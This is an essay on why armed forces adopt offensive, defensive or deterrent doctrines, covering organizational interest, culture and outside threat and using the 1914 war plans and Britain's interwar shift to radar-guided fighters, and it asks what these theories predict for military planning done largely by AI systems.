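# Organizational Interest, Culture and Outside Threat as Explanations of Military Doctrine, and What They Predict for Forces Run by AI

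## What is military doctrine, and what is a force run by AI?

Military doctrine is a military's settled view of which forces it needs and how it will fight with them. One army may expect to win by striking first with tanks and another by defending a fortified border, so the two will buy different weapons, train their officers differently and worry their neighbors to different degrees. Since the 1980s political scientists have argued over why armed forces settle on the doctrines they do. Their three main explanations are the military's interests as an organization, its culture, and the outside threats its state faces. These scholars had human armies in mind, but AI systems now analyze data for the US military and have begun to draft options for its commanders. This raises the question of what doctrine a force would prefer if AI did most of its planning and command.

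### Doctrine and its neighbors

Much of the debate goes back to *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars by the American political scientist Barry Posen. Posen begins with grand strategy, a state's theory of how it can best make itself secure, which covers diplomacy and economics as well as arms. Doctrine is the part of grand strategy that deals with which military means the state will use and how. Tactics are a level below doctrine, and Miller (2005), in *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, defines them in Clausewitz's words as "the use of armed forces in the engagement".

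A war plan applies a doctrine to one enemy, on one front, with a timetable. It has to name that enemy, but Gallo (2018) points out in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* that field manuals rarely do.

In 1940, France's grand strategy was to survive Germany's first attack and then win a long war beside Britain. Its doctrine was a tightly controlled defense that relied on firepower. Its war plan sent some of its best mobile divisions into Belgium, and its tactics covered matters such as where a battalion placed its anti-tank guns. France fell in six weeks, and scholars still disagree about which of these four levels to blame. Elizabeth Kier chiefly developed the cultural explanation of doctrine. According to Gallo, the historian Douglas Porch thinks she overstated the importance of French doctrine because she did not separate it from strategy.

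A settled doctrine can still change. Gallo counts five changes of doctrine in the US Army between the end of the Second World War and 2001, only one of them in wartime.

Scholars also disagree about where to look for a doctrine. Gallo looks in the documents that a military formally approves, and objects that Posen's case studies cite no doctrinal manuals. Posen treats the weapons that a military owns as evidence of what it means to do. Jack Snyder treats doctrine as what officers believe about war and about how to win battles. An army may print a new manual and go on buying, training and thinking as before, so it helps to compare the manual with the budget.

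### Three measures of a doctrine

Posen measures a doctrine by its aim, how well it fits the state's political goals, and its novelty. The aim can be offensive, defensive or deterrent. A state with an offensive doctrine plans to destroy the enemy's armed forces and so disarm it. The usual example is Germany's Blitzkrieg, which combined tanks, motorized infantry and aircraft for a quick victory. A state with a defensive doctrine plans to deny the enemy what it wants, as France did with the fortifications of the Maginot Line. A state with a deterrent doctrine plans to punish an attacker, even if doing so does nothing to reduce its own losses. France's later nuclear force was a nearly pure case, too small to disarm the Soviet Union but large enough to destroy some of its main cities. Deterrence does not require nuclear weapons. Posen also classes Switzerland's doctrine as deterrent, because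 the Swiss army could not hope to keep out a large invader but could inflict heavy losses on it during the invasion and the occupation.

Posen uses "integration" to mean how well a doctrine fits the state's political aims. Interwar France is a well-known failure of integration, because it had promised to help Poland and Czechoslovakia against Germany but kept an army designed to wait behind its own frontier. Innovation is the degree to which a military changes how it fights as technology, politics and its enemies change. Britain's air defense system of the late 1930s, which linked the new radar stations to fighter squadrons, is one of Posen's cases of innovation.

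Porch objects that doctrine in itself is neither offensive nor defensive. The Germans worked out their mobile methods in the 1920s to defend a weak country, and Hitler later used the same methods for conquest. Gallo largely agrees, and finds the labels more useful for studying how doctrines affect relations between states than for studying where doctrines come from. Porch's objection is a good one against anyone who labels a doctrine by its maneuvers, but it is weaker against Posen's definition, which classifies a doctrine by what the state plans to achieve. By that definition, a defender who counterattacks with tanks still has a defensive doctrine.

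Escalation, which means raising the level of threat or force in a crisis, needs the same care. A state with a purely deterrent doctrine escalates whenever it threatens to retaliate, so frequent escalation is weak evidence of an offensive doctrine. This matters for AI because researchers have mostly measured escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier studies concentrated on it and did not examine other kinds of nuclear decisions. Their paper, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, presents a test of how AI models answer questions of nuclear policy.

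### Why the choice matters

The steps that one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, even when nobody wants a war. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. A government can see its neighbor's tanks but not its intentions, so it tends to assume the worst and buy tanks of its own, which give the neighbor the same reason to worry.

The dilemma's severity depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it. Technology and geography set the balance. Trenches and machine guns helped the defender, tanks with radios helped the attacker, and the English Channel has helped the British defend themselves for centuries. A state can make itself safe without frightening others when ground is easy to hold, but when ground is easy to take, waiting is dangerous because the side that moves first may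 win.

People choose a doctrine under a given balance of offense and defense, and they can choose badly. Just before the First World War, all of Europe's land powers held offensive doctrines, and their armies then spent years failing to break through trenches. Snyder and Stephen Van Evera argue that those doctrines helped cause the war. Other scholars, including Marc Trachtenberg and Scott Sagan, have criticized that account.

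Posen gives two reasons why offensive doctrines feed arms races. If generals believe that a first strike can end a war quickly and cheaply, the state will spend heavily on the means to strike first. If they believe that attack beats defense, they will see every addition to the other side's forces as a grave threat and react strongly. His example is the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side saw the other's doctrine as offensive and partly copied it. In the ten years before he wrote, the American stock of warheads had doubled to between eight and ten thousand, and the Soviet stock had reached a similar level. Offensive doctrines can also alarm allies. According to Gallo, the West Germans thought AirLand Battle, the US Army's doctrine of the 1980s, was so aggressive that it could start a war.

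### Three explanations in brief

Posen, Snyder and Van Evera developed the interest explanation, which treats a military as a large organization that tries to gain size, wealth, autonomy and prestige and to reduce uncertainty. Offensive doctrines usually serve those goals best, so officers will tend to choose them unless someone overrules them.

In Kier's cultural explanation, civilian leaders make decisions about the army with domestic power in mind, and the beliefs and norms that officers share about their work determine which doctrine they adopt in response.

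The structural explanation comes from realist balance-of-power theory, in which states arm and form alliances to check whichever power threatens them. Outside threats, geography, allies and the balance of power push a state toward a suitable doctrine, and when danger grows, civilian leaders step in to impose one.

Posen belongs to two of these camps. He tested the interest explanation against the structural one and found the structural one, balance-of-power theory, more useful.

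### Language models, prompts, fine-tuning and agents

The AI systems that matter most here are language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer or act on written instructions. During training, software adjusts billions of numbers in the model until it predicts well which word comes next in a text. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and work through problems. A model can combine what it has learned in ways that no single text in its training contained, though its answers may well be worse where the training data are thin. The fact that models are trained to predict words therefore does not support the conclusion, drawn by some Chinese military writers whom Takagi (2025) surveys in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects outside its training data.

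A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Each prompt in Jensen and colleagues' study contains a description of a crisis, the name of the state that the model is to advise, and a list of possible actions in random order. Some prompts also say that the state's survival is at stake. By swapping states and adding sentences, they turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. They gave every prompt to every model five times because a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of a doctrinal preference, meaning a stable tendency to choose one kind of doctrine over another across situations and wordings.

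Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen material to change how it behaves. For example, Scale AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 for military planning to make Defense Llama, which is listed in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). A model family is a group of models from one developer that share training methods and much of their training material.

An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task by taking actions over many steps. A plain language model asked for a plan writes one, while an agent can also look up where the units are, run its draft through a simulation, and start again if it finds that the fuel runs out on the third day.

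### From sorting data to command

At one end of the range of military uses, AI sorts data by combining sensor reports, flagging possible targets and summarizing intelligence. Further along, it drafts options from which a commander chooses. At the far end, it plans and commands while people keep formal authority. Drinkall locates the important step using John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which American officers know well. The step comes when AI goes beyond observing and orienting, where it sharpens the commander's picture of the battlefield, and begins to suggest courses of action, which changes the options the commander decides between.

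An AI-run force is one in which AI systems do most of the planning and command work, whoever formally holds authority. Suppose AI systems gather the reports, draw up the options and rank them, and a general signs every order but has only two minutes to decide and no staff able to redo the analysis. This force is AI-run even though the general may refuse to sign, because the general has almost no basis for refusing. Posen did not write about such a case, but his argument about the security dilemma suggests that it would pose a problem for neighbors, who could count the force's drones but would have no way to inspect the tendencies of the model that directs them.

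The United States publishes the most about its military's use of AI, and it is clearly at the near end of the range. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data and finding targets, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Later in September 2026, a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department also runs a general AI portal, where xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). User counts do not measure how much the software influences people's decisions.

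AI that drafts options is newer. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that began in 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, aims to have agents draft operations plans and orders and test them in automated war games, under human oversight. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a similar tool and continuing worries about how to govern it. The Air Force also plans to use agents, but Tucker found in *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) that it will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with them.

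No public evidence shows that any military is at the far end. The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and Vincent reported that December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), that officials had deadlines to meet. The plan does not show that an AI will lead the command. Takagi found that Chinese military writers expect AI first to improve human decisions, then to write whole operational plans, and finally to dominate battlefield decisions, but that they also insist humans will rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future. China's best-known AI commander exists only in laboratory war games. Secret programs may be further along.

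### What governments have promised

Governments have been most explicit about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France agreed to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Russia, India and Pakistan have also said in some form that humans will stay in control. By Jensen and colleagues' count, that makes seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea.

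These promises cover the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not who or what prepares that decision. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects that AI could change how such information is processed, checked and presented. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that integration is under way without the safeguards needed to manage it. A state could therefore keep these promises and still have an AI-run force, nuclear or conventional, in the sense defined above.

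People usually imagine Stanislav Petrov in that last position. He was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it up the chain. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, doubts that the comparison is very reassuring, and points to an incident that CNN reported in September 2026, involving AI in the US military during the war with Iran. Petrov turned out to be right to distrust his computer, but an officer whose reports, options and recommendations all come from the same AI system would find it much harder to know when to distrust it.

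## Why would armed forces prefer offensive doctrines out of self-interest?

Posen, Snyder and Van Evera argue that human staffs tend to prefer offensive plans because attacking suits the organizations they work for. The three scholars disagree about what causes this preference, and so about what would remove it.

### Posen: fighting by the script

Posen starts from the difficulty of coordinating large numbers of people. An army cannot improvise the movement of a million men, so it relies on practiced routines for tasks such as loading trains and bringing up shells. These routines work only if the war resembles the one the planners had in mind. Militaries therefore try to reduce uncertainty, above all about what the enemy will do.

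An attacker chooses the time, the place and the order of events, while a defender has to wait and react. In *Militarism*, Van Evera (2001) quotes the American Civil War general William Tecumseh Sherman, who preferred the offensive because the enemy "would have to guess at my plans". An attack may therefore be easier to plan than a defense, even if it is harder to carry out, and Van Evera adds that organizations often prefer the task that is easier to plan.

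Posen's other two reasons concern money and independence. Attackers usually need more troops, transport and supplies than defenders, so a government that accepts an offensive doctrine must spend more on its armed forces. An offensive doctrine also helps the generals limit political interference. A government that fights defensively usually expects to negotiate an end to the war, so its diplomats have a reason to interfere at every stage. If the aim is to destroy the enemy's army, the generals can ask the diplomats to wait until that army is destroyed.

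If officers argue from self-interest, they should describe the offense-defense balance differently to different audiences, and Van Evera finds that they do. They tell a government that attacking is easy while it is still choosing a strategy, but that attacking is hard once it has chosen to attack and is setting the budget.

From the same premises, Posen also predicts that military plans will be poorly integrated with policy, because officers keep them from the civilians who could fit them to it. He expects innovation to be rare, because it upsets routines and makes senior officers' skills less valuable. Militaries will tend to fit new weapons into the old doctrine until a defeat or civilian intervention forces a change. In the 1930s, for example, the Royal Air Force resisted British civilians who wanted it to shift money from bombers to fighters. According to Van Evera, the Air Staff tried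 to close the Spitfire and Hurricane production lines as late as May 1940, a few weeks before the Battle of Britain.

### Snyder: from preference to ideology

Snyder accepts most of these motives and adds an account of how planners come to believe in the doctrine that suits them. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1989), first published in 1984, he traces their errors partly to the military's interests and partly to their habit of oversimplifying. A staff that must plan for several enemies on several fronts cannot work out every case afresh, so it needs a few fixed assumptions, and "attack is the best defense" is a convenient one. Once the staff has built its timetables, exercises and lectures around that assumption, an officer who challenges it is also challenging colleagues' work.

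*Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (Snyder, 1984) traces the German general staff's growing commitment to the offensive over about three generations. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who won Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870, taught his officers to favor short preventive wars. But he denied that anyone could plan a whole campaign in advance, and by the 1890s he thought that the defender had the advantage in combat. Alfred von Schlieffen, who became chief of staff in 1891, lacked this flexibility. He saw from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5 how strong defenders had become, and concluded that attackers would have to try harder. The officers who rose after him, such as Erich Ludendorff and Wilhelm Groener, took the offensive for granted.

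Snyder also gives civilians a larger part in creating the preference. Posen thinks any military wants an offensive doctrine, and civilians matter because they can overrule it. Snyder agrees that armies generally prefer to attack, but thinks the preference is much stronger when civil-military relations are bad. Officers who feel threatened by their own government may use doctrine as a weapon against it. If Snyder is right, a government that intervenes clumsily can make its army's doctrine more offensive.

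### Van Evera: selling the need for force

Van Evera points out that a government lawyer can leave for a private firm, but an artillery officer has only one likely employer, apart from the arms companies that depend on the same budget. Most officers have to retire in mid-life because there are few top posts, but a growing army creates more of these posts. Changes in technology and in foreign armies bring constant demands for reform, which threaten the officers whose skills would become obsolete. Militaries also have many critics at home, including taxpayers, pacifists and young men who do not want to be drafted.

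These pressures give officers strong reasons to want a larger and more independent military. In most countries they cannot respectably form a party or seize power, so they have to persuade others. They are well placed to do so because they control most of the information about defense and the public admires them. Before the First World War, the German navy recruited professors to lecture in favor of a bigger fleet, and by 1906 the German Navy League had more than a million members.

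On this account, officers promote the belief that force is needed. Van Evera lists eight misperceptions that they spread. For example, they exaggerate how hostile other states are, how easily threats will intimidate them, and how easy conquest is. A government that believes all this will buy a larger and more offensive military.

He cites a 1971 study by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, which found that in every year since the Second World War the US military had asked for 25 to 35 percent more than the president and Congress thought adequate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most agencies ask for more than they expect to get. His comparisons between services are better evidence. The services of one country face the same enemies, so the outside threat cannot explain why they see it differently, but their budgets can. In the 1950s the US Air Force wanted a nuclear strategy aimed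 at the Soviet Union's own forces, which required many bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy were content with a minimum deterrent that required far fewer. The Air Force also believed in a larger "missile gap" than Army and Navy intelligence did.

The theory also predicts that officers will play a threat down when admitting it would mean cutting the forces they already have in favor of different ones. In the 1930s British admirals neglected the danger from German submarines. Countering it would have required escorts and submarines in place of battleships. If officers exaggerated threats only out of caution, the admirals would have exaggerated this one too. Van Evera concludes that militaries want to keep their established missions and methods even more than they want to grow.

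### Do soldiers want war more than civilians do?

Van Evera argues that militaries favor doctrines, and spread ideas, that make war more likely, even though they don't want war any more than civilians do. He rejects Alexis de Tocqueville's 1835 argument that officers want war because armies grow in wartime, which speeds promotion. Van Evera finds little sign that officers see it that way, and quotes a Russian officer who complained that war "spoils the armies".

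Van Evera's evidence is what he calls a back-of-the-envelope count. Israeli officers pushed harder for war than their government before 1956 and 1967, but German generals were more cautious than Hitler, and the head of Italy's general staff advised Mussolini against war in 1940. Officers also pressed civilians for war in several countries before 1914 and in Japan before 1941, but Van Evera sets those cases aside because he thinks the officers had come to believe their own propaganda, a process he calls "blowback". Blowback may well have happened, but the exclusion weakens his argument because leaving out the most warlike militaries biases the count toward finding that militaries are not especially warlike.

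Sechser (2004) ran the first statistical test of the question in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* and found that states under military rule started significantly more armed conflicts than states under civilian control. American officers are often cautious about using force, and Sechser suggests this may be because civilian overseers can punish them for failed military ventures. If so, their caution is a poor guide to what officers would do without supervision.

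The result counts against Van Evera but does not settle the matter. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, points out that soldiers are more likely to take and hold power in states whose neighbors threaten their territory, and such states have more occasions to fight, whoever rules them. Kim compared military dictatorships with civilian ones and found that the link between military rule and starting conflicts disappeared once he controlled for territorial threats. Sechser and Kim both measured how often states start conflicts, not what doctrine their armies hold, and an army with an offensive doctrine can go decades without a war. So the claim that soldiers want war no more than civilians do remains open, and the claim that armed forces prefer offensive doctrines needs separate evidence.

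### The armies of 1914

Most of that evidence comes from Europe before the First World War. By 1914 attackers had to cross open ground against repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire. Railways also helped defenders by carrying reserves quickly to any point where the enemy threatened to break through. An invader that advanced beyond its own railheads had to rely on track that the retreating side might have wrecked.

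Soldiers had plenty of warning about the strength of the defense. At Plevna in 1877, entrenched Turkish troops inflicted huge losses on the Russians who attacked them, and in South Africa the Boers held off much larger British forces. The evidence from the Russo-Japanese War was more mixed. Attacks on trenches caused terrible casualties, but the Japanese did most of the attacking and won, and official French observers took the war as proof that the offensive was superior.

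Some of the reasoning was very bad. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, retells a calculation by Ferdinand Foch, the French general who later commanded the Allied armies. In it, 2,000 men attack 1,000, and each man fires once a minute, so the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man can fire ten times a minute, the attackers' surplus rises to 10,000, so Foch concluded that better firearms favor the attack. But the ratio is still two to one, and the attackers, who must leave cover to advance, now face 10,000 bullets a minute instead of 1,000, while many of their own bullets hit the earth in front of a trench.

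Van Evera thinks much of this was deliberate deception, because officers discussed the power of the defense in private while praising the offensive in public. Snyder's account leaves more room for sincere error. Foch's calculations fit either view, so the armies' plans and the alternatives they rejected are more useful to study.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Schlieffen's plan, complete by 1905, relied on Russia needing about two months to deploy fully. Most of the German army would sweep through Belgium and northern France in three or four weeks, encircle Paris, and then turn east. Schlieffen and his successor, the younger Moltke, knew that they had too few troops, that supply would be difficult, that invading Belgium might bring in new enemies, and that the French could move men by rail to block the advance. Schlieffen's own war games showed the French doing so. Van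 Evera notes that Schlieffen, in his private papers, called the plan "an enterprise for which we are too weak".

The general staff believed that this plan, whatever its flaws, was the best one available. But according to Snyder, after 1891 it refused to consider the elder Moltke's alternative, a defensive strategy with forces split equally between west and east. In 1912, after Austria-Hungary had complained about how little help it would get against Russia, the staff ran a war game in which Germany attacked Russia first. The French broke through in the west because the staff had given them Belgian and Dutch troops and had cut the number of German defenders unrealistically. In games held around the turn of the century, a small German force had stopped a French attack. The rigged game is strong evidence of bias, since open-minded planners would have had no reason to rig it.

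Civilians hardly interfered with military planning. When Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow learned that the army meant to violate Belgian neutrality, he deferred to Schlieffen. As a result, military plans and diplomacy were very poorly integrated. German diplomats hoped to use the threat of force to win small successes in crises, but the army could not mobilize without starting a general war.

The French army adopted an all-out offensive for more domestic reasons. Until the 1890s it had worked fairly well with republican ministers, and its plans mixed defense with counterattack. The Dreyfus affair, in which the army wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason and resisted efforts to clear him, destroyed the trust between them. A new war minister, Louis André, chose commanders for their politics, cut military service to two years and wanted reservists to do more of the fighting.

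French officers and politicians agreed that short-service conscripts and reservists could hold a defensive line but could not carry out a bold attack. An offensive doctrine was therefore an argument for long service and a professional army. In 1911 the commander-in-chief, Victor-Constant Michel, proposed using reservists to defend the Belgian border. Joseph Joffre and other senior officers, drawing on the ideas of Colonel Loyzeaux de Grandmaison, attacked the proposal and had him dismissed. Joffre took his place, and in 1913 the army regained three-year service. When war came, the French offensive left too few men to meet the Germans coming through Belgium, the route Michel had wanted to guard.

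France is probably Snyder's best case, because its doctrine changed while the defender's advantage was, if anything, growing. But other things changed too. The Agadir crisis of 1911 brought France and Germany close to war, and France's Russian ally was recovering from its defeat by Japan.

In 1910 Russian planners still intended to defend, but within about two years they were preparing to attack Germany and Austria-Hungary at the same time. Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany, while Mikhail Alekseev and most of the regional commanders wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Snyder thinks either attack would have made military sense. But both groups had powerful supporters and no civilian could choose between them, so Russia adopted both plans without enough troops for either. Organizational interest explains the double commitment well, but it is a much weaker explanation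 of why Russia decided to attack at all.

The opening offensives of all three countries failed. Van Evera argues that faith in the offensive had also made the crisis of July 1914 more dangerous, because it made moving first seem so valuable. Snyder is more cautious. He found that no army expected a two-day lead to win the war, since each assembled its troops well behind the frontier. Russia did hurry, but mainly because it feared that Germany would surprise France.

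### Did the offensives protect allies?

In *1914 Revisited* (Sagan, 1986), Scott Sagan argues that a state may need an offensive doctrine to protect an exposed ally, because it cannot help that ally by staying behind its own frontier. If Russia had done so in August 1914, Germany could have sent nearly its whole army against France and dealt with Russia afterwards. Sagan accepts that the war plans left little time for diplomacy. But on his view the plans followed from the alliances, so there is less need to explain them by the self-interest of generals.

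The argument works best for Russia. Danilov doubted that Russia could fight Germany alone, and wanted to invade East Prussia because he feared that Germany would otherwise knock France out of the war. That was a good reason to invade East Prussia, but not to launch a second offensive as well.

Sagan's alliance explanation fits Germany badly, because Austria-Hungary, the exposed ally, objected that the German plan did too little for it. For France, the problem is timing. The alliance with Russia dated from the 1890s and gave France a reason to attack early, but the French army did not adopt its extreme doctrine until 1911, after the quarrel over reservists. Sagan gives a sound reason why a state might want some capacity to attack, but he does not explain why the French attacked in the way they did or why the Germans would not seriously consider alternatives.

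### What did German planners expect?

In *The New History of World War I* (2007), Lieber uses newer historical research to argue that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his account, they had no blueprint for quick victory and did not misjudge modern weapons. If he is right, the offensive doctrine served the state's aims and can be explained without assuming a biased general staff. Lieber also notes that many of the scholars who made 1914 a famous case were looking for parallels with the US-Soviet arms competition.

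The evidence on whether German planners expected a quick victory is mixed. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Schlieffen was convinced that Germany could beat France within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts in his private papers. The younger Moltke kept developing the plan even though he came to expect a long war.

Snyder and Lieber debated this directly in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). Snyder's 1984 work already contained part of an answer, since it describes planners who saw the flaws in their plan and left them out of later drafts without solving them. Van Evera likewise says that officers privately doubted what they publicly promised. Evidence that Moltke was gloomy therefore does little damage to either account, though it does count against any simpler story in which the generals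 sincerely expected an easy win. But if the theory can explain confident generals as deluded and gloomy ones as deceptive, then no evidence about what generals expected can count against it. It has to rest instead on evidence that staffs refused to study alternatives and rigged war games.

Lieber's claim about German aims is harder to answer, because a state that wants to dominate a continent needs an army that can attack. Snyder replies that German civilians had almost no part in making the plan. They appointed Schlieffen because he was next in line, without having read his ideas, and he turned west because Russia had strengthened its defenses in Poland. But Snyder also says civilians could have intervened and chose not to, partly because a quick, decisive war appealed to them. The German army's interests and the government's ambitions therefore both favored an offensive plan, and it is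 difficult to say how much each contributed. Lieber's evidence does not concern the French army's quarrel with its own ministers, so France now supports the interest explanation better than Germany does.

### The separate causes

The three versions contain at least eleven causes. Kier objects that a defensive doctrine can serve some of the same interests, so the table lists only why these theorists expect offense. The last column sorts the causes in a way none of the theorists does, by whether each would remain if the planners had no jobs, ranks or pensions to lose. This distinction will matter when the planners are machines.

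| Cause | Why it favors offense | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A single employer | Officers back doctrines that keep their service large and well funded | Careers |
| Scarce promotions | An offensive doctrine needs more forces, which create more senior posts | Careers |
| Fear of obsolete skills | Officers whose skills lie in attack resist a shift to defensive missions | Careers |
| Prestige | The promise of a short, decisive war raises the standing of officers | Careers |
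| Domestic critics | Showing that force is useful helps to protect the budget and the jobs it pays for | Mostly careers |
| Autonomy | Politicians have less reason to interfere before victory, which protects both jobs and plans | Both |
| The need for a script | The attacker can follow a prepared plan while the defender has to react | Planning |
| Simplification | A fixed rule in favor of attack spares planners from working through every case | Planning |
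| The duty to look for threats | Planners who study dangers all day see enemies as implacable, so striking first looks prudent | Planning |
| Bad relations with civilians | Officers use doctrine to defend the army against its own government | Neither directly; it strengthens the other causes |
| Belief in one's own propaganda | Officers repeat the case for attack until they believe it and teach it to their successors | Careers at first; later, teaching alone can sustain it |

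## How would outside threats shape doctrine?

Between the world wars, Germany prepared to attack and France to hold a fortified frontier, while Britain at first relied on bombers to deter Germany and then, from 1937, gave priority to fighters. Self-interest alone would not predict these differences if every military wants money, autonomy and less uncertainty, because it should then push them all toward the same kind of doctrine. The structural explanation starts from the fact that these countries faced different dangers and had different neighbors and allies.

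### How a threat reaches the planners

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will respond to stronger rivals because no higher authority protects them. This alone does not explain doctrine, because someone within the state has to change it in response to the threat. In Posen's account, political leaders do this through civilian intervention, overruling or redirecting the military's own choice.

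In Gallo's summary, the process begins when an enemy grows stronger, an important new technology appears or defeat starts to look likely. Politicians who had left the generals alone then ask what the war plans would achieve, and demand changes if the plans do not serve the state's policy. They usually know too little about war to design new plans themselves, so they need a "military maverick", an officer who has the expertise and is willing to break with colleagues.

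Posen therefore expects both integration and innovation to improve as danger grows. When danger is low, civilians lose interest and the military follows its own preferences, as the interest explanation describes. The two theories partly apply to different periods, and the history of a doctrine should show which one explains it. If the structural explanation is right, major changes should come soon after threats increase, and politicians should have helped bring them about.

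Scholars disagree about whether outside threats strengthen civilian control. Van Evera expects threats to weaken it, because a state under threat builds a larger and more prestigious military that can more easily dominate its government. Michael Desch, in *Civilian Control of the Military*, is closer to Posen and expects civilian control to weaken when the outside threat is low. Germany before 1914 fits Van Evera better, since its chancellors thought the country was surrounded and still deferred to the general staff, while Britain in the 1930s fits Posen better. Threat may give civilians a motive to intervene, but their ability to do so seems to depend on the country's institutions.

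### Which situations favor which doctrine

Posen argues that a threatened state's best doctrine depends on what it wants, where it is and who will help it, so he does not expect all such states to prefer one type. The table lists the main conditions, and only some of the examples are his.

| The state's situation | Expected doctrine | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants more territory | Offensive | It cannot take land by waiting | Germany in the late 1930s |
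| It has an exposed ally | Offensive | It can relieve the ally only by attacking the ally's enemy | Russia in 1914, with France under attack |
| It faces several enemies | Offensive | It may be able to defeat one before the others are ready | Israel in 1967 |
| Its position is getting worse | Offensive | It will have less chance of winning later | Japan in 1941, with its oil running out |
| It is content with its borders and can hold them | Defensive | It gains nothing by attacking and would alarm its neighbors | Finland in the 1930s |
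| It depends on strong allies | Defensive | It needs to hold out until they arrive, and striking first might put them off | West Germany in the Cold War |
| It is too weak to win or to hold its ground | Deterrent | It can still make conquest cost more than it is worth | Switzerland |

The first condition, a state's aims, comes from within the state. Two states with the same neighbors and geography may want different things, and the theory takes those aims as given. Much of its success in explaining Nazi Germany's doctrine comes from knowing what Hitler wanted. The other conditions come closer to testing the theory, because an observer can count a state's enemies and allies without first knowing what its leaders want.

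### Britain turns from bombers to fighters

Britain is the best example of civilian intervention. In the 1920s the Royal Air Force built its doctrine around the bomber, which it expected to deter an enemy or, if war came, to break the enemy's industry and morale. This suited the RAF as an organization. The army and navy could both claim a use for aircraft in their own operations, but only long-range bombing gave the RAF a mission independent of them.

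There was also a respectable military argument for it. Carter, in a study published by the US Air Force's College of Aerospace Doctrine, argues that the defender's usual advantages of position and time do not exist in the air. Fighter squadrons cannot dig in across a road the enemy has to use, as an army can, and before radar they often did not know where the enemy was. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of the British government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He was arguing for limits on bombing, according to Cortes (2026) in *The Strategy of the Boffins*, but his speech mainly alarmed the public. The public had reason for alarm, since fighters in the RAF's 1934 exercise intercepted only two in every five attacking aircraft.

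Until 1932 the British government told the armed forces to assume there would be no major war for ten years. Hitler came to power in 1933, and Britain responded fairly quickly. In July 1934 the government and Parliament agreed to spend £50 million on rearmament and favored the RAF over the army and navy, because Germany could threaten Britain from the air sooner than it could at sea. The RAF then had about 800 aircraft, and a year later the Luftwaffe had almost 2,000.

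More fighters would be of little use if they could not find the bombers. A government committee calculated in November 1934 that the RAF needed sixteen minutes' warning of aircraft flying at 250 miles an hour, so it would have to detect them about seventy miles from the coast. In January 1935 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard to look for a solution. Two radio engineers, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins, calculated that a proposed "death ray" would not work, but Wilkins remembered a Post Office report that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals. They suggested using radio waves to find the bombers instead.

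Hugh Dowding, the officer in charge of RAF research and supply, released 10,000 pounds for work on radar once Watson-Watt had demonstrated the idea. Cortes points out that radar also helped Dowding in his rivalry with the advocates of bombing, because he could now argue that money spent on fighters would not be wasted. In trials at Biggin Hill airfield, officers and scientists worked out how to turn radar reports into orders for pilots. By the end of 1936 the trials had convinced the RAF that it could intercept 90 percent of daylight raids, provided the bombers kept to a constant altitude. By September 1939 twenty working radar stations along the coast could reliably detect aircraft sixty to seventy miles away.

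The politicians intervened decisively in December 1937. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, argued that the RAF's task at the start of a war was to stop Germany from knocking Britain out, not to knock Germany out, so that Britain and its allies could win a long war later. The cabinet agreed and gave fighters priority despite the Air Staff's objections. Inskip's argument is a good example of integration because he derived the air force's task from the country's plan for the whole war. But fighters were also much cheaper than bombers, and the Treasury was worried about the cost of rearmament. The cabinet might have decided differently if the safer policy had cost more.

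In the summer of 1940 Dowding, who had led Fighter Command since 1936, used the system to send his squadrons only where radar showed they were needed. The Luftwaffe had far more aircraft but failed to win control of the air, and Germany gave up its plan to invade. This outcome is strong evidence that the doctrine was good, but much weaker evidence about why Britain adopted it, because a military can reach a good doctrine for bad reasons.

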